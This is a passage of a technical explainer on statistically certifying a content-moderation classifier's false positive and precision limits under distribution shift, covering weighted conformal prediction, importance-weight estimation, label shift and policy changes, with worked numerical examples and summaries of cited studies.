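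The advantage disappears when the limit is smaller than the affected group. At a 1% limit, the subgroup fills the whole tail, and T is 21. In the file-upload example, long documents make up 20% of the new harmless messages, so T equals the maximum weight of 10. With 20,000 old labels, γ is about 0.55 percentage points, so at most 0.45% of the weight can lie above the threshold, which puts the threshold at about 0.93. With fewer than about 6,000 old labels, γ would exceed 1% and the classifier could block nothing. Content classifiers tend to have tight limits, so the tail average will help them only when the messages that have become much more common are still very rare.

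The weights' common factor cancels in the threshold but not in γ, so the developer has to scale the weights to average 1 over the old harmless messages before computing γ.

### When it beats the other methods

Pournaderi compared his method with rejection sampling and with two versions of weighted learn-then-test. The models in these experiments predict a number, and each method produces an interval around the prediction. A wider interval corresponds to a higher blocking threshold, so narrower is better as long as the guarantee holds. For the subgroup example, these are the median widths at 95% confidence, relative to the weighted quantile without a safety margin:

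| Calibration inputs | Weighted quantile with margin | Rejection sampling | Weighted learn-then-test (Hoeffding–Bentkus version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

The weighted quantile here uses a sharper concentration inequality, which makes γ roughly a tenth smaller. It produced a usable answer in all 24 settings tested with rare large weights. Ordinary rejection sampling did so in 21, and its intervals were wider in all of them. The learn-then-test version in the table gave intervals 4% to 44% wider than the weighted quantile's wherever it worked. The comparison did not include the betting version.

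Rejection sampling gave narrower intervals than the weighted quantile when large weights were common. In a smooth shift with a maximum weight of 4 and a tail average almost as high, its intervals were 10% wider than the baseline's, compared with 13% for the weighted quantile. The weighted quantile depends mainly on the tail average rather than the maximum weight, but its inequality is looser than the exact binomial bound that rejection sampling uses. Pournaderi calculates that, for small alpha and large samples, the weighted quantile is better if the tail average is below about 45% of the maximum weight at 95% confidence, or 59% at 99%.

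By this rule, rejection sampling suits the file-upload example, where the tail average is 100% of the maximum. This matches the earlier calculation, in which rejection sampling allowed a threshold of about 0.92, slightly lower than 0.93. Clipping the largest weights can change the ranking, and clipped rejection sampling often did best when there were only 2,000 calibration inputs.

Unlike the weighted quantile, rejection sampling involves a random draw, which can greatly affect the true error rate. Pournaderi reran the method 300 times on one calibration sample of 5,000 from the subgroup example, changing only the random numbers. The true error rate ranged from 1.2% to 6.7%, against a limit of 5%.

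The weighted quantile needs more information than rejection sampling, because the developer has to know K and T as well as the maximum weight. The developer can estimate these from unlabelled old messages, but measuring a rare subgroup takes many messages. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration inputs, the weighted quantile's intervals were 29% wider than the baseline when 10,000 unlabelled inputs were used, compared with 19% for rejection sampling. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs, the two methods were about equal. With a million, the weighted quantile's intervals were 13% wider than the baseline, compared with 18% for rejection sampling.

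The safety margin is also larger than usually needed. On four real datasets with artificial shifts, the error rate at the inflated threshold exceeded the limit in at most 0.3% of calibration samples, although delta allowed 5%. Much of the excess margin comes from assuming that the inputs above the threshold have the largest possible weights. That assumption adds less excess in the file-upload example, where blocked harmless messages tend to be long. Their average weight at a threshold of 0.80 is about 6.9, not far below the worst case of 10.

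### Changes in the proportions of known groups

Many product changes alter the share of traffic from each known group, such as a customer, language or file type. In *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) study a shift in which only these shares change and the inputs within each group keep the same distribution. If group k makes up a share qₖ of the new population and has nₖ calibration messages, each of those messages gets a weight of qₖ/nₖ. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of weights reaches 1 − alpha. It does not depend on the new message's weight, so the system can apply it without knowing the message's group.

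Leaving out that weight has a small cost. The expected false positive rate is at most

alpha + the largest value of qₖ/nₖ among the groups in the calibration sample.

In the ten-message example, the largest value is 0.60/2 = 0.30, so with alpha at 0.25 the method guarantees only an upper limit of 55%. In the file-upload example, the largest value is 0.20/400, or 0.05 percentage points, so a developer who wants a 1% limit can set alpha to 0.95%.

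The proof compares the new message with the nₖ calibration messages in its own group. The new message is equally likely to be any of these nₖ + 1 messages, counting itself. Swapping it with one of the others moves a weight of qₖ/nₖ, so the quantile level shifts by at most that amount. The proof holds for any group sizes, so the developer can label extra messages from a group that is about to grow.

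If the developer estimates the new shares from m unlabelled messages, the guarantee weakens by at most a further 1/(m + 1), or about 0.01 percentage points with 10,000 messages. Bhattacharyya and Barber contrast their result with a general bound by Lei and Candès, which weakens as the average error in the weights grows. In the file-upload example, estimating the old share of long messages from a separate sample of 20,000 would weaken the guarantee by about 0.4 points under that bound, eight times as much.

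A single small group can still pull coverage below the target. In a simulation with an 80% target, Bhattacharyya and Barber gave one group a single calibration point and every other group 100. When there were few groups, coverage fell about as far below the target as when all the groups had only one point. They made this case as hard as possible by putting the small group's scores right where the threshold falls, and they expect the average group size to matter more in typical problems.

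For a false positive rate, the group shares must again be shares of harmless messages, not of all traffic. If the fraction of harmful messages within each group hasn't changed, the developer can calculate the new shares by multiplying each group's old share of harmless messages by the ratio of its new traffic to its old traffic, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

If a new group has no calibration messages, the method places that group's whole share at infinity. In the Thai example, the threshold at a 1% limit becomes infinite, so the classifier blocks nothing. This is useless for moderation, but safer than relying on the weighted estimate of 0.5%.

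Like ordinary conformal prediction, group weighting gives only a marginal guarantee, so a developer who needs high confidence still has to add a safety margin. When every group has plenty of labels, separate thresholds give a stronger guarantee, because the limit then holds in every group. At a 1% limit, though, a group needs at least 99 harmless calibration messages before its threshold is finite. Group weighting is more useful when there are many small groups. A developer with 400 equally large business customers and 50 labelled messages from each couldn't set separate thresholds, but group weighting would loosen the limit by only 0.005 percentage points.

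## Estimating the weights and accounting for their error

Reweighting and weighted conformal prediction both need importance weights. So far the developer has known these exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them by comparing unlabelled messages from before and after the launch. Labelling more old messages doesn't correct errors in the weights. In the file-upload example, if the developer estimates the new share of long documents at 16% when it is actually 20%, the reweighted false positive rate converges to 1.06% as labels are added, rather than to the true 1.2%.

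### Where the weights come from

#### Counting known groups

Traffic logs often record a message's language, file type or customer, so the developer can calculate each group's weight by dividing its new share of traffic by its old share, as with long documents. With a million old messages, the developer would know the old 2% share of long documents to within about 0.03 percentage points.

As before, these weights are right only if the mix inside each group hasn't changed. Splitting long documents into spreadsheets, contracts and scanned pages makes that assumption more plausible, but it leaves fewer messages to count in each group, and perhaps none from before the launch.

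#### A classifier that tells old from new

When nobody knows which groups matter, the developer can pool unlabelled old and new messages and train a second classifier to guess which period each one came from. Let e(x) be the probability it gives that message x is new. If the pool holds N_old old messages and N_new new ones, then for a perfectly trained classifier

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = [N_new · P_new(x)] / [N_old · P_old(x)],

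because the odds compare how many new and old copies of x the pool should contain. Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (N_old / N_new) · e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) gives the same formula. Suppose the pool holds 40,000 old harmless messages and 10,000 new ones. It then contains 800 old long documents and 2,000 new ones, so the classifier should give a long document a 71% chance of being new. The odds are 2.5, and multiplying them by four, the ratio of old to new messages in the pool, gives the correct weight of 10.

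This method is least reliable where the weights are largest. A probability of 99% means odds of 99, while 99.5% means odds of 199, so an error of half a percentage point doubles the weight.

#### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching skips the probabilities and looks directly for weights that make the old sample resemble the new one. Write φ(x) for a list of features of a message, xᵢ for the n old messages and zⱼ for the m new ones. The method chooses the weights wᵢ that minimize

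‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(zⱼ) ‖²,

where every weight lies between 0 and a cap B, and the average weight is close to 1. If the only feature were "is this message long?", the long messages would need an average weight of 10 to make up 20% of the weighted sample. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two messages are, lets the developer match a very long list of features without writing it out.

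In tests on predicting molecular properties, Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that these weights cut the gap between intended and actual coverage by more than half, compared with existing methods. They also prove a bound on that gap, but it is too loose for a content classifier. One of its terms is (5 + √(½ ln(1/delta))) / √n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. In the file-upload example, where n_eff is 7,500, that term alone is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take an effective sample size of about 390,000.

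Their selective version handles poor overlap by dropping new inputs that the old ones can't match, while keeping at least a chosen share. The guarantee then covers only the inputs that remain. After a launch in Thai, the certificate would leave out Thai messages, and the developer would have to label some of those separately.

#### Slices written by people who know the product

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) uses slicing functions, which are yes-or-no questions that people write about an input. For file uploads, a developer might ask whether a message is longer than 2,000 words, contains a table or includes code. Ten questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, too many to estimate reliably how often each occurs. The method therefore fits a formula in which each answer, and each chosen pair of answers, multiplies the weight by some factor.

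Slices help by leaving out differences that don't matter. Suppose the updated app adds a new version number to every message. No old message has that number, so every old message has a true weight of zero, and the reweighted false positive rate is 0% even if the classifier blocks half of all harmless messages. Chen and colleagues construct a similar example, in which an irrelevant feature with no overlap always makes the estimate zero. The developer can avoid this problem by weighting by length and leaving out the version number.

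But the slices must capture every property that both changed and affects the classifier's mistakes. If the launch brought in more legal documents and no slice detects them, the estimate is biased. The data from before and after the launch must also overlap on the slices. In the paper's experiments, the estimates of a model's accuracy were up to three times as accurate as standard ones when the slices captured the whole shift, and up to twice as accurate when the slices were noisy and incomplete. These are estimates, so a developer would need to add a bound to get a certificate.

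### When old and new inputs are perfectly separable

Many developers would use embeddings instead of slices. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and it captures far more about the text than the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. But if each embedding has more numbers than there are messages in the samples, a simple classifier can almost always find a combination of those numbers that perfectly separates the old sample from the new one, even when both come from the same population.

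Such a classifier gives every old message almost no chance of being new, so all the estimated weights are close to zero. Developers often set a minimum weight for stability, which in this case raises every weight to the same value. Equal weights don't distinguish the old messages that resemble the new ones from those that don't, so the correction has almost no effect.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found this failure in three of the four safety classifiers it tested. Essentially every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1 for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but the study had only 300 old examples for calibration and 200 new ones for testing. The new examples were jailbreaks from public collections, paraphrased harmful prompts, or prompts with an added string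 of characters optimized to fool a classifier.

A developer could easily miss this. A low effective sample size usually indicates poor overlap, but the effective sample size is highest when all the weights are equal. For the three failed classifiers it was 300 out of 300, which looks like excellent overlap.

Leong then compressed each embedding to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage (the share of examples whose label set contains the right label) rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 numbers the failure returned for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it returned for both. Leong did not measure how compression affected coverage under the other two kinds of shift.

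Leong's explanation of why the weights failed is more convincing than the proposed fix. Every old example was harmless and every new one was harmful, so there were no old harmful examples to give more weight to. The weights could raise coverage only by letting more labels into the sets. A set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always counts as correct but doesn't classify the example, and Leong did not measure how often this happened. Part of ShieldGemma's gain also comes from measuring it against 69%, its coverage without any weighting. The study's other figures imply coverage of about 76.5% with the failed weights, so compression added about 13 points to that. The failed weights had raised coverage only because the method gave each new example a fixed weight of 1, ten times that of an old one, which moved the threshold slightly.

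The weights for the fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, did vary, but avoiding the failure wasn't enough. On paraphrased prompts, the weights raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, well short of 90%.

In a check that would be useful to any developer, Leong randomly split a single population into a pretend old sample and a pretend new one, so the correct weight for every message was 1. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the classifier trained to tell the two samples apart was correct 94% of the time on its own training data but did no better than chance on other data, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Compressing the embeddings to eight numbers reduced that share to zero.

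If the classifier can still separate old from new almost perfectly on data it wasn't trained on, the two populations do differ, and compression may only hide the difference. The developer then has to decide whether the difference is irrelevant, like a change in version number, or a loss of overlap that calls for new labels.

### Weights based on the model's scores

Another way to shorten the description of an input is to keep only the model's scores. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, sort the model's scores for all candidate labels and estimate weights from the sorted list. They use the weights to estimate how often a label set of fixed size misses the right label. They tested this on photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, using two image models, and on a second set of photographs with a natural shift. In both tests, weights based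 on scores gave more accurate estimates than weights based on embeddings.

With large samples, the method is exact only if the classifier misses old and new inputs with the same sorted scores equally often. Otherwise, the estimate is off by the average change in that miss rate. For example, if a model stays confident on blurred photographs but is wrong more often, the estimate will be too low. Meghrazi and Li report that their estimates still tended to be too low. The equal-miss-rate condition probably failed in Almeida and colleagues' DomainNet experiment. Even when score-based weights are better than embedding-based ones, they may therefore not be accurate enough for a certificate.

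A content classifier gives each message only one score, so the condition is hard to meet. A developer that is allowed to read the new messages can check whether the condition holds by labelling a few hundred of them with scores near the threshold.

### Paying for the error in the weights

#### Half the mean absolute error

Suppose the developer runs weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights ŵ, rescaled to average 1 over the old population. These weights are exactly right for some population, namely the one obtained by reweighting the old population with them. The guarantee holds there. No event can differ in probability between that population and the real new one by more than

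½ · (old-population average of |ŵ − w|).

The expected error rate on the new population is therefore at most alpha plus this amount. The half appears because any weight added in one place must be missing from another, so the average counts it twice. This is the Lei and Candès bound mentioned earlier. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, quote it without the half, which is the safe form if the weights have not been rescaled.

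The bound is large relative to a 1% limit. If the developer estimates the share of long documents at 16% instead of 20%, the weights misplace 4% of the new population, so the limit rises from 1% to 5%. This error changed the file-upload estimate by only 0.14 points, but the bound must cover the case where the classifier blocks every misplaced message.

Weights that are more accurate on average don't always give a better estimate of the error rate. Meghrazi and Li show that a reweighted error rate depends on the weights only through the share of the total weight that falls on misclassified items. In one of their experiments, recalibrating the classifier that distinguished old data from new made the weights more accurate on average but the estimated error rate less accurate.

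#### Confidence limits on binned weights

The developer can't calculate the average error of its estimated weights, because that requires knowing the true weights. It can put confidence limits on the weights if it sorts messages into a few bins and assumes the weight is constant within each bin. Meghrazi and Li note that Park and colleagues used bins with uncertainty intervals in their work on prediction sets and found that this helped.

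Suppose the developer finds 400 long documents among 20,000 old harmless messages and 2,000 among 10,000 new ones. Exact binomial limits put the old share between about 1.8% and 2.2%, and the new share between 19.1% and 20.9%. Dividing the new share by the old share at the extremes of these ranges gives long documents a weight between about 8.5 and 11.8. The same calculation for short documents gives a weight of at most 0.83. If each of the four limits has a 1% chance of being wrong, all of them hold with at least 96% confidence.

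The developer then uses the least favorable weights in those ranges. With 16 long and 98 short false positives, the estimated rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.35%, before allowing for sampling error in the labelled sample. The 4% chance that a range misses the true weight must also be subtracted from delta, so a 95% certificate would leave only a 1% chance of failure for the bound on the error rate. Larger log samples narrow the ranges and usually cost much less than labels.

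#### Clipping and a stricter target

A few very large weights can spoil a certificate even when they apply to very few new messages. If a kind of message grows from one in a million old messages to 0.5% of new ones, each old example of it gets a weight of 5,000, and a single example could move the threshold a long way. Wang and Goel cap the weights at a value B and compensate for the lost weight by aiming for a lower error rate than the one they want to guarantee.

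The true weights average exactly 1 over the old population. Any shortfall in the average after clipping therefore equals the weight that the cap removed:

clipping bias = 1 − (old-population average of min(w, B)).

With a cap of 10, the rare kind loses just under 0.5 percentage points. A developer with a 1% limit could set the threshold for an error rate of about 0.5%, minus an allowance for estimation error. They can estimate the bias by averaging the clipped weights over a separate sample of old messages, which needs no labels. With a 1% limit, clipping still doesn't suit file uploads, because long documents make up too much of the new traffic.

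Wang and Goel also apply the cap while estimating the weights instead of afterwards. They use least-squares importance fitting, which chooses the weight function that minimizes

½ · (old-sample average of w²) − (new-sample average of w).

The reweighting identity implies that, for large samples, this expression is half the mean squared error of the weights plus a constant, even though the developer never sees the true weights. Searching only among capped functions makes it harder to fit a huge weight to a handful of messages.

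The theory gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how large the true weights are, and in the paper's experiments on wildlife-camera photographs, coverage was more stable than with ordinary weighted conformal prediction. But the sample size the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the ratio of the cap to the allowed mean absolute error. With a cap of 10 and an allowed error of one percentage point, the main term is about a trillion old messages, before unspecified constants. This is a sufficient number, and far fewer may be enough, but a developer can't cite the theorem for a 1% limit with a realistic amount of data.

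### When no certificate is possible

All these corrections assume something about the shape of the weights, such as that they are constant within bins or belong to a known family of functions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper studies a system that decides some inputs automatically and passes on the rest. The goal is to certify both that at most a share alpha of the automatic decisions are wrong and that the system decides at least a share beta of the new inputs. Without the second condition, a system could meet the first by deciding almost nothing.

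Suppose the developer knows only that no weight exceeds some limit B of 2 or more. Liu and colleagues prove, for alpha and beta both equal to one half, that no valid procedure then works for every such shift. For any amount of data, there is a shift under which the system would meet both promises by a clear margin, but a valid procedure fails to certify it at least half the time.

A shift can go undetected. Suppose that no two messages are ever alike, and that the launch eliminates half the possible messages and doubles the frequency of the rest. If the classifier was wrong equally often on both halves, its error rate stays the same. If the surviving half contains all the messages it gets wrong, the error rate doubles. The labelled old messages show some of the classifier's mistakes and the unlabelled new ones show some of the surviving messages, but no message appears in both samples. If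 the surviving messages follow no pattern, the developer can't tell the two cases apart.

#### The stratified model

The developer can obtain a certificate if they fix a list of K groups before looking at the data and assume that the weight is constant within each group. Under this stratified model, only K numbers are unknown, and the developer can estimate them by counting. The procedure of Liu and colleagues works as follows.

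1. Split the labelled old inputs into two parts, and the unlabelled new inputs into two parts.
2. Use one part of each to count the groups, and estimate each weight as the new share divided by the old share, capped at B.
3. Calculate an allowance ρ for the total weight error in the groups that the system would decide automatically.
4. On the remaining labelled inputs, compute an upper bound on the average of ŵ · (L − alpha), counting inputs that the system passes on as zero. The error promise passes if this bound is at most −ρ.
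5. On the remaining new inputs, compute a lower bound on the share that the system decides. The automation promise passes if this is at least beta.
6. Repeat for every threshold on a list fixed in advance, dividing delta among the tests. Certify the passing threshold with the highest bound on the automated share, or refuse if none passes.

Step 4 uses the loss minus alpha, as in the test of Almeida and colleagues. Since this difference always lies between −1 and 1, an error in the weights can't move the average by more than the mean absolute weight error in those groups. Requiring the bound to be below −ρ instead of below zero allows for that error.

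Estimating the weights and accounting for their error makes certificates much rarer. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 settings, at least 1,000 times each. Their method issued certificates in 583 settings with known weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version issued a false certificate. A plug-in baseline with no formal guarantee under shift issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them its certificates were false too often for chance to explain.

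In one setting, the method with known weights succeeded in every run with 16,384 examples in total, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two methods also differ in how they divide delta and check the automated share, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of this 64-fold difference.

The method certifies less often as the number of groups grows. With about a million examples, it certified every run with 4 groups, 72% of runs with 8, and none with 16. Using fewer groups therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but broader groups make it less plausible that the weight is constant within each one. If the weight varies inside a group and is higher where the classifier makes more mistakes, the certificate can be false. Liu and colleagues found false certificates in simulations designed to produce this situation, and nothing in the unlabelled data would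 have revealed the problem.

Using estimated shares carries a far smaller penalty in group-weighted conformal prediction, because the method guarantees only an average error rate and doesn't certify how much the system decides. A developer who needs high confidence therefore can't use it to avoid the larger penalty.

#### Why refusing is a legitimate result

Under the definition of delta, a procedure may refuse to issue a certificate. A procedure that always had to issue one would sometimes certify a system whose error rate is too high. A refusal means that the data and assumptions don't support a certificate, not that the classifier has failed, since a good classifier is also refused when there is too little data.

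Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering, with Wikipedia passages as the old population and news articles as the new one. To certify a model, the method had to guarantee at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% of questions answered. It did not certify either of the two language models in any of 2,000 runs, 1,000 with each. Using labels from the new population, the researchers estimated that one model could answer about 5% of questions within the 10% limit and the other about 21%. Both figures are far below 60%, so withholding certification was probably right, and more data would not have helped. But the method has not yet certified anything on real data, so these results do not distinguish it from a procedure that never certifies.

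A refusal also shows which test failed. If no threshold met the automation promise, more unlabelled new inputs may help. If some thresholds met it but all of those failed the error test, the developer may need more labelled old inputs, better weights or a better classifier. For a content classifier under a 1% limit, the million or so examples that the method needed in simulation would often cost more than the 1,900 fresh labels that can be enough to certify a classifier whose actual false positive rate is 0.5%.

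## Changes that input weights cannot repair

Input weights correct for a change in how common each kind of message is. They don't correct for a change in what counts as harmful, and they can't provide evidence about messages that the old population never contained. They are also unsuitable for label shift, where the developer has to weight labels instead of inputs.

### Label shift and precision

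Under label shift, certificates on the false positive rate and the false negative rate remain valid, but a certificate on precision may not. Write π for the share of messages that are harmful, D for the share of harmful messages that the classifier blocks, and F for its false positive rate. Then

precision = π · D / [π · D + (1 − π) · F].

If D is 90% and F is 1%, precision is about 48% when 1% of messages are harmful, and about 15% when 0.2% are. The classifier treats each kind of message as it did before, but a much smaller share of the messages it blocks is harmful.

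To get back to 48%, the developer has to raise the threshold. The odds that a blocked message is harmful equal the odds of harm in all traffic multiplied by D/F. Harm is now about a fifth as common, so D/F has to be about five times as high. If the new threshold catches 70% of harmful messages, it can block only about 0.15% of harmless ones.

#### Finding the new share of harmful messages

The developer needs to know π to choose that threshold, and nobody has labelled the new messages. But the logs show how many messages the classifier blocked. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover π from that number. Because label shift leaves D and F unchanged, the share of all messages that the classifier now blocks is B = π · D + (1 − π) · F, which gives

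π = (B − F) / (D − F).

This is the earlier correction for raters' mistakes, with the classifier in place of the rater. In the example, B falls from 1.89% to 1.178%, so π is 0.178/89, or 0.2%. Each label's class weight is its new share divided by its old share, which gives 0.2 for harmful messages and about 1.008 for harmless ones.

With more than two classes, the developer solves the matrix equation C · w = b, where C is the confusion matrix, which gives the share of old messages with each combination of decision and true label, and b gives the share of new messages that received each decision. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as C is invertible, which with two classes requires only that D and F differ. Every label in the new population must also occur in the old one.

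The estimate is less reliable when harmful messages are rare. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the weights that is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. Even with a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the rarest class's share of the old messages, so if 1% of them were harmful, 1/σ² is at least 10,000.

#### From class weights to a certificate

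A certificate has to allow for errors in the estimated weights. In a simulation with 100 labelled old examples and 100 unlabelled new ones, conformal prediction with estimated class weights fell short of its 90% target, even though the estimates were right on average (Li, Han and Ma, 2026, *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*).

Li and colleagues start with an exact binomial interval for every entry of C and b. They count a set of weights as plausible if it satisfies the equation for some values inside those intervals. Linear programming, a standard way to maximize or minimize a quantity under linear constraints, then finds the highest and lowest plausible value of each weight. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) had already used such intervals, but it carried them through each step of solving the equation, which widens them unnecessarily. Li and colleagues prove that their ranges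 are never wider than the ones that method produces.

Suppose the developer has labels for 100,000 random old messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and decisions for a million new ones. If each of the six intervals (four for C and two for b) has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, all six hold with at least 97.6% confidence. The weight for harmful messages then lies between about 0.05 and 0.37, while its true value is 0.2. This range is wide because a small error in F causes a large error in the estimate of π. If F were 1.1% instead of 1%, the developer would estimate from the same logs that only about 0.09% of messages are harmful.

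To certify precision, the developer can reuse the test of Almeida and colleagues on the labelled old messages, with class weights in place of input weights. The developer uses the lowest plausible weight for harmful messages and the highest for harmless ones, because that combination gives the lowest precision. The 2.4% chance that an interval is wrong is subtracted from delta, leaving 2.6% for the test.

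Under label shift, conformal prediction needs class weights only if a single threshold covers both labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that coverage degrades without these weights, and they correct it by estimating the weights from unlabelled data. If the developer calibrates on harmless messages alone, every message has the same weight, so the weights cancel. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues state that a guarantee for each label separately implies a guarantee under any label shift.

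#### What if it isn't label shift?

The same logs can support very different conclusions, depending on the assumption used. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two assumptions for estimating how many comments are toxic. One is label shift. The other, which is close to covariate shift, is that a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic as before.

In the example, the second assumption implies that 48% of blocked messages are still harmful, along with about 0.1% of the rest. The harmful share of traffic would then be about 0.66% instead of 0.2%, and precision would be unchanged. A change in the share of blocked messages produces a larger change in the estimated harmful share under label shift, and a smaller one under the second assumption. If the share of blocked messages fell below 1%, the label-shift formula would give a negative π.

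Wu and Resnick find that the choice between the two methods matters less when the classifier is more accurate. A perfect classifier blocks exactly the harmful messages, so both methods give the right answer. A content classifier with a precision of 48% is far from perfect, so the choice matters a lot.

### Conditional shift

Suppose users send exactly the same messages after a launch as before, and the only open question is whether the content policy still forbids questions about lock-picking, as in the earlier example.

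| New policy on lock-picking questions | Input weights | Reweighted false positive rate | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as before | All 1 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| Permitted | All 1 | 0.57% | 1.17% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both rows, so any method that uses only those data and the old labels must give the same answer for both, even if more logs are collected. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) also point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that if the inputs haven't changed, the estimated change in performance is zero, while the real change could be anything.

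In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two new populations with the same inputs but different labels, one of which needs a higher threshold. They prove that a rule chosen without new labels can be valid for both only by being more cautious than necessary on one. In the lock-picking case, a developer who must limit false positives under either policy has to let these questions through. If the policy still forbids them, this lets harmful messages through for no benefit.

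The proof assumes nothing about how old and new labels are related. Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose one that lies between label shift and no assumption. The labels and a few features may change together, but the other features must be distributed as before once those are known. For example, abuse could become more common in uploaded files and rarer in chats, as long as abusive files and abusive chats each look the same as before. On real shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. The method wouldn't help with the lock-picking rule, because the old data contain no lock-picking questions labelled harmless that could be given more weight.

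In theory, a separate weight for each combination of message and label would repair any shift that preserves overlap. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for conformal prediction, but note that the developer has to know those weights. The developer can estimate them mainly under covariate shift and label shift. When conditional shift accompanies a change in inputs, as probably happened in the DomainNet experiment, input weights correct only part of the problem.

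#### A rewritten policy

A policy change is the easiest form of conditional shift to handle, because the developer knows that it happened and has both versions of the rules. If users keep sending the same mix of messages, the old messages are still a valid sample and only their labels are out of date. Raters can relabel them under the new policy, and the developer can then recompute the exact bound. If the mix of messages has changed too, the developer relabels the old messages first and then reweights them.

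Relabelling the 20,000 harmless messages from the running example would miss the problem, though. Raters had marked lock-picking questions as harmful, so that sample doesn't contain any. The developer has to use a random sample of all old traffic instead. It can save work by relabelling only the messages that the changed rules might affect, but it should also check a random selection of the rest, because a keyword search will overlook some affected messages. As with a pipeline change, this requires the original messages, so the developer must have kept them.

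#### Users who adapt to the classifier

People who want harmful answers notice which messages the classifier blocks and change how they write. Harmful messages then look different, which violates the label shift assumption. Wording that used to come almost entirely from harmless users may now often hide a harmful purpose, which violates the covariate shift assumption if the label depends on that purpose. The messages may also be entirely new, in which case overlap fails.

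Class weights can be badly misleading here. Suppose that 1% of messages are still harmful, but the classifier now catches only 19% of them instead of 90%. It blocks about 1.18% of all messages, the same share as when four fifths of the harmful messages had disappeared. The formula for π would again give 0.2% as the harmful share. The developer would conclude that abuse had fallen sharply, even though the classifier was missing most of it.

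If the new scores don't fit any mixture of the old harmful scores and the old harmless ones, that rules out label shift. A good fit doesn't confirm label shift, because abusers may have learned to write messages that score just like harmless ones.

Fresh labels show the new false negative rate, but only for the period in which the developer collected the messages. If the developer responds by changing the threshold, people will adapt to that too. A certificate on false negatives is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one on false positives.

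#### A controlled comparison

Priye and colleagues tested repairs for label shift and conditional shift on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Like an automatic blocker, the system acts only when it is confident, though the requests are not moderation data. The target was for at least 90% of its actions to be correct. Coverage here means the share of requests on which it acts.

The researchers created label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the assistant's known tasks, to 30%. They created conditional shift by keeping the inputs unchanged and turning some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors.

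| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, 30% out of scope | None | 0.753 | Not given |
| Label shift, 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Label shift, 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | Fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Conditional shift, 10% severity | Fresh labels | Nothing certified | 0 |

Exact weights restored precision, but the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it acted on more requests but missed the 90% target, so the guarantee did not hold.

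Under conditional shift, input weights had nothing to correct. Fresh labels brought precision back above 90% at 5% severity, but roughly halved coverage. The precision figures are averages over only the runs in which the system acted, and at 10% severity it never acted. This is probably because about a tenth of even its most confident answers were now wrong, so no threshold kept the error rate clearly below the 10% limit. The developer would have needed a better classifier, since more labels would not have changed this.

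### Inputs with no old counterpart

When a product accepts images for the first time, overlap fails for the images, as it did for Thai messages in the earlier example. But the old labels are still usable for text, which may be most of the traffic. The developer can split the new population in two, reweight the old labels for the text, and label a fresh sample of images.

Let s be the share of harmless messages that contain an image. The overall false positive rate is

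(1 − s) · (rate on text) + s · (rate on images).

Suppose the reweighted text messages give an upper bound of 0.8% at 98% confidence. The developer also labels 500 randomly chosen harmless images and finds that the classifier blocked six. The exact bound for images is then about 2.6% at 97.5% confidence. If s is 10%, the combined limit is

0.90 × 0.8% + 0.10 × 2.6% = 0.98%,

so the classifier passes the 1% limit. Without the image labels, the developer would have to allow for the classifier blocking every image, and the limit would be 10.7%.

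The chances of error add up, as they do when Priye and colleagues certify several groups at once. The text bound fails with probability at most 2% and the image bound with probability at most 2.5%, which leaves 0.5% of a 5% delta for an error in s. This sum is valid even if the two samples are not independent.

As with importance weights, s must be a share of harmless messages, but the logs count all messages. If images make up 10% of traffic and the developer can show that at most 5% of traffic is harmful, s is at most 10/95, or 10.5%. The certificate in this example holds until s reaches about 11%. Above that, the developer needs a tighter bound for one of the groups, even if the classifier still works as it did when tested.

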